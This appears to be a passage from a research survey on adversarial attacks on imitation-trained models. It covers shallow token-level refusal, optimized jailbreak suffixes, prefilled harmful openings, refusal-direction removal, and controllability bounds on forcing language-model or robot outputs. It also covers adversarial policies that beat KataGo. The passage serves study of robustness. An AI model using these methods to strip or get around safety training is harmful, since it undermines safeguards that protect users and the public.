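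### Why the opening words matter so much

None of this explains why a few agreeable words lead to a full harmful answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the base models they were built from, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Safety training had mainly taught the models to open with a refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

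The arithmetic shows why this is fragile. Split a harmful answer $h$ into its opening $h_1$ and the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.95. The model then gives the harmful answer less than once in a thousand tries and looks safe in ordinary tests. A suffix that raises the first factor to 0.95 brings the product to about 0.9 without changing the second.

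Qi and colleagues confirmed this by writing the opening of the model's reply themselves. Llama 2 7B Chat continued harmfully in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given the first forty. Starting the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful replies to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma, about as low as for the chat models.

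One explanation is a gap in the training data. People who write example replies for a chatbot either help or refuse, and hardly anyone writes half of a bomb recipe and then refuses to continue. Reinforcement learning doesn't fill the gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the bad openings it would need to practice recovering from. A robot trained to imitate demonstrations has the same problem in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

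Qi and colleagues filled the gap by training Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off partway and turns into a refusal. Harmful continuations after five tokens fell from 42% to 2.8%, and the success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method does.

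The remaining 18 or 19% suggests that a suffix does more than produce an affirmative opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the same with a different test, in which blocking the suffix's influence on the template tokens defeated most of the attacks even when they supplied the affirmative opening themselves.

### Does the gibberish mean anything to the model?

Some suffixes are partly readable. One that Zou and colleagues found contained a recognizable request to restate the first sentence affirmatively, which is close to the search's objective. Others had no such phrase.

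Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that does the work of an ordinary prompt. They took a prompt $p^*$, sampled 100 replies to it, and searched for another prompt $p$ under which those replies were as probable as possible. Their measure of success was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid p^*) - \log \pi(y \mid p)\big],$$

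which is zero when both prompts lead to the same distribution of replies. For a request to describe how stars form, the search produced a string of word fragments with "of stars" in the middle and a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, shown the same replies and asked to guess the prompt, wrote a sensible English question with a divergence of 16.3. By this measure, the gibberish was closer to the original than the English was.

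Over 100 prompts, the gibberish beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when the search started from that guess, but barely more than half the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Many of the garbled prompts kept a few words of the original, so a person might have worked out the topic. The garbled prompts often worked on other models too. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 of 100 replies from Gemini Pro, 62 of its own, and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

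Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, looked for structure in gibberish optimized to make models write chosen sentences. Prompts aimed at sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or a similar token, although the sentences never did. The model had presumably learned to associate such tokens with encyclopaedic prose. The prompts were as improbable as random strings, as measured by perplexity. But each token predicted the next slightly better than in random strings, though much less well than in English.

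If these prompts form a language, it is more brittle than English, in which a sentence usually survives the loss of a comma. Changing or deleting a single token broke more than 70% of the prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97% of those for Llama 2. The prompts seem to work through many learned associations that happen to add up to the desired output, a few of which a person would recognize.

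Cherepanova and Zou also found toxic sentences no harder to produce than harmless ones, and concluded that safety training may not extend to such unusual inputs. But the toxic sentences were among the most predictable to the models, which could partly explain this result.

### A failure of imitation or a thin layer of refusal

How much these attacks count against the human bound depends on what the underlying imitator would do without a suffix. Qi and colleagues gave their 330 harmful requests to base models, with no suffix and no prepared opening. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 69% of them, and the base version of Gemma 7B did so for 85%. Zou and colleagues found that Pythia 12B, another base model, complied nearly every time when they told it to begin with "Sure, here's", and an optimized suffix did no better.

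When a suffix makes a chat model comply, it largely returns the model to what the imitation-trained model would have written without refusal training. Refusal can also be removed with little effect on other abilities. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 70B, it scored 63.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 63.0% before. An attack success rate of 98% therefore mostly measures how shallow the refusal training is, and is weak evidence of how badly the model imitates people.

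It is a separate question whether the base models' own figures of 69% and 85% match human behaviour. A base model continues documents, and on the web a question often comes just before an answer. To check, someone would have to record how people continue a page that opens with a harmful request.

Part of the result does count against explaining the compliance as imitation. Developers often teach refusal by supervised fine-tuning on example replies, so a model that complies when a suffix is added no longer acts like the people who wrote those replies. Arditi and colleagues tested their suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, which they classify as having learned to refuse through fine-tuning without preference optimization. It is close to a clean test case, a model trained only on text by people who refuse, but its earlier training included text by people who comply.

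Vicuna learned to converse by copying ChatGPT, its demonstrator, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of such a gap. With suffixes optimized on Vicuna, Vicuna complied almost every time and GPT-3.5 about a third of the time. The threefold difference is only approximate because the two tests used different sets of requests. But it shows an imitator departing from its demonstrator under attack, even though the demonstrator was also vulnerable. Because the demonstrator was a chatbot, this is evidence about imitation in general and does not directly test the human bound.

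Gibberish also fits poorly with Wolf and colleagues' account of a language model as a mixture of authors, in which each sentence of a prompt is evidence about who is writing. No group of authors writes optimized suffixes, so a suffix isn't evidence for any of them. If it still moves the model towards a malicious author, the shift comes from how the model extrapolates beyond its data rather than from how people write.

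Base models are the best place to look for this kind of error, since they have no refusals to remove. Melamed and colleagues found garbled twins for prompts on the Pythia models too, and twins found on larger models worked well on smaller ones. A pure imitator can therefore respond to a garbled string much as it responds to a clear sentence. People might do the same if enough of the original words survive, but are unlikely to if almost nothing is readable.

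## How much of a language model's output can a chosen prompt force?

An attacker who optimizes a suffix usually targets a few words of agreement and lets the model write the rest. The attacker can use the same search to target any text, such as a libel or a command to delete a file. Whether this succeeds depends on how much of the output a prompt can determine. Researchers have studied this question with ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system, such as an aircraft, into a chosen state.

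### Forcing a single token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the text so far as the state of a language model and the prompt as the means of steering it. They assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same input always leads to the same output. Let $x_0$ be a text that the attacker cannot change and $u$ a prompt that the attacker puts in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that at least one permitted prompt makes the model produce. For prompts of at most $k$ tokens it is

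$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \text{ makes the model continue } u + x_0 \text{ with } y \,\}.$$

The prompt can be any string of tokens, including the meaningless ones that an earlier analysis by Soatto and colleagues had left out.

Nobody can list the whole reachable set, so Bhargava and colleagues measure it on samples. They draw pairs of a text $x_0$ and a target output $y$ from a dataset, and call the model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on that dataset if

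$$\Pr\big[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\big] \le \epsilon.$$

If a model is 10-0.03 controllable, for example, then for at least 97% of pairs of text and target, some prompt of ten tokens or fewer can force the target. The definition is worst-case over prompts, because one working prompt per pair is enough, but average-case over texts and targets.

In their experiments, they took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, and searched for prompts that would make three base models produce a single target token next. They built prompts of up to three tokens backwards, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step and keeping the best. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient, the method used to find optimized suffixes. The table shows the percentage of targets for which they found a prompt of at most ten tokens.

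| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that actually comes next in Wikitext | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.0 |
| One of the 75 tokens the model finds most probable | 89.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| A token drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4 | not tested | not tested |

The first two rows are easier tests, because the model often already gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. The last row is harder. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, and short prompts forced almost half of them, even though nearly all would be absurd as the next word of a given Wikipedia sentence.

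Among the tokens that the search could force, the required prompt length was almost unrelated to the token's original rank. A prompt of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to make one of the least probable tokens the most probable. A low probability in ordinary text therefore doesn't prevent someone who can choose the prompt from forcing an output. These were base models, so the prompts had no refusal training to overcome.

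All of these percentages are lower bounds on what is reachable, because a search can fail even when a working prompt exists. Falcon-7b has about $10^{48}$ possible ten-token prompts, while the gradient search tried about 26,000 prompts at each length (34 rounds of 768 candidates). The share of Wikitext targets that the search failed to reach fell roughly exponentially as prompts grew longer, so prompts of more than ten tokens would probably have reached more.

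### What no prompt of a given length can reach

Proving that an output is unreachable requires ruling out every possible prompt. Bhargava and colleagues do this for a single self-attention layer, one part of a language model. For each token, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors contributed by the tokens it attends to. Some of these vectors come from the $k$ tokens the attacker controls and the rest from the fixed text. For the layer's output at token $i$ to equal a target vector, the attacker's tokens must cancel the part of the fixed text's contribution that is at right angles to the target.

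Let $r_i$ be the length of this right-angled part when the layer sees the fixed text alone. The theorem is that no $k$ control tokens can produce the target if, at any position $i$ of the fixed text,

$$r_i > k\,\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u.$$

Here $M_u$ is the largest norm allowed for an attacker's vector, and $\sigma_v$ is the most that the layer's weights can stretch it. Before the layer normalizes the attention weights to sum to one, token $i$ can give at most $e^{\alpha}$ to each of the attacker's tokens, and it gives a total of $g_i$ to the fixed text. Each extra token therefore lets the attacker cancel up to $\gamma_i$ more of the disagreement. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the disagreement it can overcome, so the theorem excludes a smaller set of outputs.

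This is an upper bound on the reachable set, but no one could use it to certify that a chatbot will never write a given sentence. It covers only one layer, while a language model stacks many such layers with other components between them, and Bhargava and colleagues leave the full stack as an open problem. The bound can also be loose, because $\alpha$ is calculated as if the attacker's vectors line up perfectly with the directions to which the layer is most sensitive.

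A simple count gives a limit that does hold for the whole model. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one continuation of $x_0$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^k$ prompts of $k$ tokens, so they reach at most $V^k$ different outputs, while there are $V^t$ possible outputs of $t$ tokens. The reachable share is at most

$$\frac{V^k}{V^t} = V^{\,k-t}.$$

With $V = 50{,}000$, prompts of ten tokens reach at most about one in $10^{47}$ of the 20-token outputs.

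Random sampling hardly changes this. It gives every string at least a tiny probability after any prompt, but a single prompt can give a probability of 1% or more to at most 100 outputs of a given length. The number of outputs that some prompt makes at least that likely is therefore at most 100 times the number of prompts, and a factor of 100 is negligible next to $10^{47}$.

The limit offers little reassurance, because almost all strings of 20 tokens are gibberish and the outputs it excludes could all be among them. If a fluent writer has about 20 reasonable choices for each next token, there are about $20^{20}$, or $10^{26}$, fluent texts of 20 tokens. There are $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, so counting alone doesn't rule out that every fluent text can be reached from many different prompts.

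The count does restrict longer outputs. On the same assumption, a ten-token prompt can single out at most about 36 tokens of fluent text, and a particular 500-token page needs a prompt of at least 139 tokens. An attacker who wants one exact page must therefore supply a good part of the information in it, but this limit doesn't apply if any page of working instructions would do, because there are a great many such pages.

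### Forcing whole strings

Zou and colleagues used their suffix search to target exact strings as well as affirmative openings. They searched for a separate suffix for each of 500 harmful strings, which averaged about 16 tokens, and counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the string exactly. The attack succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna 7B and 57% on Llama 2 7B Chat.

Those strings were readable English, which the last two rows of the table suggest is much easier to force than random tokens. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested random targets. He gave Pythia 70M, a very small base model, a context of 40 random tokens and picked a target at random. He then replaced the first few tokens of the context, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn, until the model produced the target.

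He had to replace about 12 input tokens to force one output token half the time, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. For two and four tokens, that is about eight input tokens per output token. The single-token result agrees well with that of Bhargava and colleagues, whose ten-token prompts forced a random token 46% of the time, although they used a different search method and a model a hundred times larger.

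The counting limit allows one output token per input token, and real models are several times harder to steer than that. Part of the gap may come from the search method, which never revised a token after choosing it.

Fort's main experiments gave the attacker more power. A language model first looks up each input token in a table and turns it into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called its embedding. Fort left the tokens alone and changed these vectors directly. Because the numbers can vary smoothly, he could use ordinary gradient descent. The longest random target that he could force half the time, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number $a$ of tokens whose vectors he controlled:

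$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, a.$$

By changing the vector of a single token, an attacker could dictate about $\kappa$ tokens of arbitrary output, word for word. For Pythia 70M, $\kappa$ was about 24, and for the 1.4-billion-parameter version it was roughly 120 to 130.

This looks like a violation of the counting limit, but one vector contains far more information than one token. Fort compared the two in bits. If each vector has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, the number of input bits that the attacker must control to fix one output bit is

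$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}.$$

In Pythia 70M, each vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits, or 8,192 bits. An output token takes about 15.6 bits to specify, so 24.2 tokens take 378 bits. The ratio of 8,192 to 378 gives a $\chi$ of about 22.

Fort describes this ratio as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25 bits of input for each bit of output. That range fits the five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The ratio was higher for three models outside that family, at 27 for Microsoft's Phi-1.5, 29 for a model trained on children's stories, and 49 for Phi-1. The linear growth seems to carry over between models, at a rate that depends on how each was trained.

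Input and output tokens hold the same number of bits, so an attack that needs eight input tokens to control one output token uses about eight input bits per output bit. The attack on vectors in the same model uses 22. Fort thinks it very likely that the model does not use all 16 bits of each number in a vector, which would bring the two figures closer together. A vector can force much more output than a token mainly because it holds more bits.

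Fort saw no loss of control when up to 100 random tokens separated the changed vectors from the target. With 2,000 tokens in between, nearly the model's full context window, one vector still fixed about eight output tokens.

A chat user controls only tokens. But Fort points out that some systems feed retrieved documents or images into the model directly as vectors, so whoever supplies an image has some influence over inputs that vary continuously.

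### Any output at all, with a free choice of vectors

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether training can prevent an attacker who controls the input vectors from producing certain outputs. They proved that the standard building block of modern language models is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it, whatever the block has learned.

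The reason is a design choice called pre-layer normalization, which engineers adopted because it makes training more stable. A block built this way takes a vector $x$, rescales it to a standard size, applies some learned function $f$ to the result, and adds the original $x$ back:

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x.$$

Rescaling keeps the input of $f$ within a fixed range. Since $f$ is continuous, its output can't exceed some maximum length $M$. The block therefore adds a correction of length at most $M$, however large the block's input is.

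The case of a single number shows why this is enough. If $g(x)$ is always within $M$ of $x$, then $g$ is very negative when $x$ is very negative and very large when $x$ is very large. A continuous function that does both must pass through every value in between. For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab fix a target $y$ and look for an $x$ with

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The right-hand side has length at most $\|y\| + M$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point. This point is the required input, because it satisfies $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, and adding $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ to both sides gives $g(x) = y$.

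A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective. The proof assumes nothing about $f$ except continuity, so safety training cannot remove the property while the architecture stays the same. But the property does depend on the wrapper. Jiang and Haghtalab also proved that simple two-layer networks, and ordinary attention without the wrapper, are not surjective for a substantial share of possible parameter settings.

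They tested the result on GPT-2. Their targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, written years after the model was trained, and 25 strings of random words. For each position in a target, they optimized an input vector until the model predicted the desired word there. This succeeded for all 45 targets.

The experiment differs from an attack on a chatbot in two ways. First, a person typing a prompt can choose only among the vectors in the model's table, one for each token in the vocabulary. These are isolated points in a continuous space, and there is no reason to expect the vector in the proof to be one of them. Second, the counting limit applies to any attacker who has to use tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems assume direct control of the vectors and do not cover attacks by typed prompts.

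They also gave themselves a fresh input vector for every word of output. A chatbot reads the prompt once and then continues from its own words. Jiang and Haghtalab show that surjectivity fails in this setting even with a free choice of vectors in the prompt. Suppose the model's first output vector $b_1$ becomes its next input. The whole stack can move a vector by at most some constant $C$, so the second output $b_2$ must satisfy

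$$\|b_2 - b_1\| \le C,$$

and no prompt can produce two successive outputs further apart than that. The bounded correction that made every single output reachable here rules out most pairs. But this is a statement about vectors. It doesn't put any particular pair of words out of reach, and a real chatbot converts each output into a token before reading it back.

Robots are more exposed on both counts. Their observations are continuous, and a new one arrives before each action. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a transformer policy designed for a walking humanoid robot, which computes each action from all the observations and actions so far:

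$$b_t = \mathrm{Rob}(a_1, b_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, b_{t-1}, a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $b_t$ the action. An attacker can pick $a_1$ to force the desired $b_1$. The history is then fixed, the second action depends only on $a_2$, and the attacker can pick that in turn. Continuing in this way forces any sequence of actions whatever. The engineers of the humanoid trained it by reinforcement learning, but because the proof ignores training, it applies equally to a policy of the same design cloned from human demonstrations.

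Jiang and Haghtalab suggest that the attacker's input might be a video clip played to the robot. The theorem does not fully support this, because it lets the observation be any vector. A camera produces only pixel values within a fixed range, and the proof may need values far outside it. Many robots also measure their own joint angles, which an attacker does not control by playing a video. The corollary shows that training alone cannot make an action impossible for such a network, but it does not show whether any real scene would trigger that action.

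### Requests drawn at random

All of these results concern the best prompt an attacker could find. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), an Apple-led project, instead looked at how much control people get from sensible requests, and found surprisingly little.

In their main experiment, they asked a model for a story with a given level of formality between 0 and 1, rather than for an exact string. They scored the story with a separate model and told the first model whether it was too formal or too informal. This continued for five turns. They repeated the experiment with many requested levels and many opening lines of conversation, and counted a level as controllable if requests reached it, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of the openings.

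None of three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) covered the whole range within five turns when given only the instruction. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. The models often overshot after feedback, even though it gave both the requested and actual scores. Larger versions of Qwen did better, but the 14-billion-parameter version still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Image generators had similar trouble, and the best was typically off by three or four when asked for a certain number of objects.

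Before running the experiment, Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that there were inputs that produced the requested levels, including the two extremes. Those levels were therefore in the reachable set, even though most requests failed to produce them.

Their method makes it easy to see what kind of guarantee they obtain. They divide the possible measurements into $N$ bins and draw $m$ random inputs. If

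$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sample has reached every bin that a random input reaches with probability $p$ or more. With ten bins and $p = \delta = 0.05$, this takes only 104 inputs, whatever the model. It is a strong result for so few samples, and it needs no access to the model's parameters.

The guarantee does not cover outputs with a probability below $p$, which are the ones an adversary looks for. If one prompt in $10^{12}$ makes a model write something terrible, an experimenter would need about $3 \times 10^{12}$ random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Gradient search can find such a prompt in far fewer tries. Cheng and colleagues list reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a possible future use of their toolkit.

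The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can be hard to steer with ordinary requests and easy to steer with an optimized string. They can seem to conflict because one paper uses "controllable" for what the best available input can do, and the other for what a random input can do. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, call work that joins language models to control theory fragmented, with no unified framework. The results on optimized inputs are the relevant ones for judging how safe an imitation-trained model is against an attacker.

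### Known strings and unknown content

A model's reachable set is the range of outputs that some input can make it produce. A model can have a very large reachable set without breaking the human bound, because people have a very large one too. A patient person who is asked to copy out a line of random letters will do it. A perfect imitator of that person would also copy whatever it was given, so every short string would be reachable for both.

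Whether a forced output falls outside the range of human responses depends on the prompt that forced it. If the prompt asks the model to repeat a sentence, repeating it is a normal human response. If the prompt is ten unrelated tokens and the next word is one that Falcon-7b had ranked near the bottom of its vocabulary, a person would be very unlikely to have written the same word. A list of reachable outputs leaves out the prompts, so it can't show whether the model has left the range of human responses. It also can't show whether the model has left the range of human skill, because an attacker can force a model to print a correct proof by dictating it.

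The link to the human bound is stronger for robots. Nobody demonstrating how to load a dishwasher would swing a knife at a bystander, whatever the kitchen looked like, so that movement is outside the demonstrator's range of outputs. If an attacker can produce an observation that forces the cloned policy to make that movement, the attacker can drive the policy outside that range.

An attacker who forces a chatbot to print a known text gains no new information. Jiang and Haghtalab compare this to a game of repeat-after-me, and note that it cannot reveal personal data or weapon designs that the attacker lacks. The text can still do damage when its source matters, as when a company's chatbot appears to libel a customer. Forced output does more damage when a system carries it out, since an attacker may know exactly which command deletes a database or which path takes a drone into a window.

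Comparing the number of bits in a prompt and its output helps to show whether the text came from the prompt or the model. A ten-token prompt carries at most about 156 bits, while a 500-token passage with 20 reasonable choices per token takes about 2,160 bits to specify. When ChatGPT was told to repeat the word "poem" forever, it recited long passages of web text. The prompt was far too short to have contained them, so they must have come from the model's parameters. In the GPT-2 experiment, by contrast, the experimenters supplied a whole vector for each word, which is much more information than the sentence contained. Jiang and Haghtalab rightly warn that such an output is not evidence of what was in the training data.

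Optimized suffixes combine the two. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, the attacker has to force only the affirmative opening, which the attacker already knows. The answer after it requires no further bits of input and can be as long and useful as the model's knowledge allows.

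## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak but optimized opponents?

An attacker who forces text out of a language model writes the whole prompt before the model starts, but an attacker in a board game must supply the input one legal move at a time, and the victim's replies become part of the next input. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one fixed opponent in this way. It doesn't need to play well in general. The best-known examples beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player.

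In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures every stone in it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

### Training an adversary against a frozen KataGo

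KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses these outputs to explore continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo's strongest network. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to choose the opponent's moves, whereas a Go program's search normally assumes the opponent chooses moves as the program does. It therefore favoured moves that work against KataGo, even if a good player would easily refute them.

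The adversary started with random parameters, so it would have lost every game against the finished KataGo and learned little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version from KataGo's training. Each time the adversary won often enough, they replaced its opponent with a stronger version, and later they gave the opponent more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well and won on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. Wang and colleagues manually barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

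They then repeated the training against the patched program and got a second adversary with a different strategy, the cyclic attack, which also works on KataGo without the patch. They estimated that training this adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the figure at 10% because they use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The table shows the second adversary's results against the unpatched program when the adversary used only 600 visits per move.

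| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search helps, but slowly. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

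The adversary is a poor player. It earned a beginner's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, a novice, beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues looked for this circular pattern of wins because it shows that the adversary exploits a particular weakness in KataGo. A program that was better at Go than KataGo would beat the novice too.

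### How the cyclic attack works

The attack leads KataGo to build a group that forms a closed loop around some of the adversary's stones. In a small invented example of the danger, KataGo plays Black and has a closed rectangular ring of 16 stones around a row of five points. White has stones on four of those points, and the fifth is empty. White also has safe stones on every point next to the outside of the ring. The empty point is the last liberty of both the black ring and the four white stones inside it.

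Black can capture the four white stones by playing on that point. The space they leave is large enough for Black to keep two separate liberties that White can't fill at the same time, so the ring is permanently safe. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes the point and captures all 16 stones. A beginner who counts liberties would see that Black must play there at once. KataGo's network can rate such a ring as safe and rank a move worth a few points elsewhere above the capture.

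In real games the adversary needs many moves to set this up. Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo, again as Black, estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of four stones that looked dead by normal standards. It played most of its other stones near the edges, which left the centre to KataGo. From move 74 it slowly surrounded the black stones that had grown around the square. KataGo could have saved those stones with a simple move at any time until move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin.

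In 25 games against the adversary, KataGo with ten million visits made its decisive mistake about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six for a version with less search. The adversary seems to have learned to set traps that take more moves to close, which the search is less likely to find in time.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself causes the error. They took positions with a closed ring and changed one or two stones to break it. The changes barely affected the score and did not alter the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the closed and broken rings very differently. Inside the network, the difference was largest in a few channels (sets of activations that cover the whole board) of one late layer. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels.

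David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it struggle to judge such groups because they are normally very rare. KataGo also uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu proposed that such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on larger groups.

A neural network can evaluate these games accurately. In the games that KataGo lost by passing, the adversary's own network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, close to the true figure of 98.8%. The adversary's network had trained on such games, whereas KataGo had trained by playing itself, which hardly ever produces them.

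People can also use the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, when each was searching with 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on a public server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

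The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still assumed that the opponent would move like KataGo. Pelrine's results suggest that the weakness is common among these programs, and that the adversary transferred badly because its play was closely fitted to KataGo's.

### Three defences and new attacks on them

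In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Five months later, the original adversary won only 6% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games against it with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, using about half the compute of its original training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary still used a ring, but placed it elsewhere on the board. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

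Wu kept adding positions as players found new versions of the attack. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting networks and two other defences, training new adversaries against each. All the attacks in the table except the "gift" attack capture a ring.

| Defended network | Attack | Network's visits per move | Adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
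| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42 |
| New network without convolutions | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78 |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attacks that beat its predecessor, but an adversary still beat it by leading it to build a larger, longer ring. Tseng and colleagues describe all the ring shapes they found as easy for a human to handle.

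In the gift attack, a different exploit, KataGo needlessly offers the adversary two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had treated as dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though the network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack becomes less effective when KataGo searches more.

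In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo until it resisted the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it won again, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final network beat the earlier adversaries nearly every time, given some search. But the last adversary in the series still beat it often, and so did another that had never played the networks from the intermediate rounds. With less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended network, this other adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did help. The defence also made KataGo weaker overall, since the network from before the nine rounds beat the final one in 66% of games.

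The third defence tested Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate any two parts of the board directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans. It also lost to a cyclic attack, and even the original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, so convolution alone can't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with transformers, which Tseng and colleagues report is more robust but still vulnerable.

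Defending against one fixed adversary takes little computing, and every defence increased the computing needed to find the next adversary. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that none of these programs meets. A program is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently and substantially improve its results by taking over some of its moves. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over but gives no hint about what to play. Against the cyclic attacks, an amateur who took over in time would capture the stones inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs can find this defence almost every time.

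### Attacks on players that imitate people

KataGo learned without human games, so its losses don't show that imitation-trained models fail in the same way. If self-play is the cause, a network trained on many people's games might avoid this weakness, although rings of stones are rare in ordinary human games too.

Losing is also weak evidence that an imitator has left the human range, because people lose too. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Go programs that only imitate have not passed the middle of the expert range on online servers, even when trained on games by top experts and masters, so a strong opponent would beat them without any special attack. A better test is whether an opponent can make an imitator do something that the people it copies never do.

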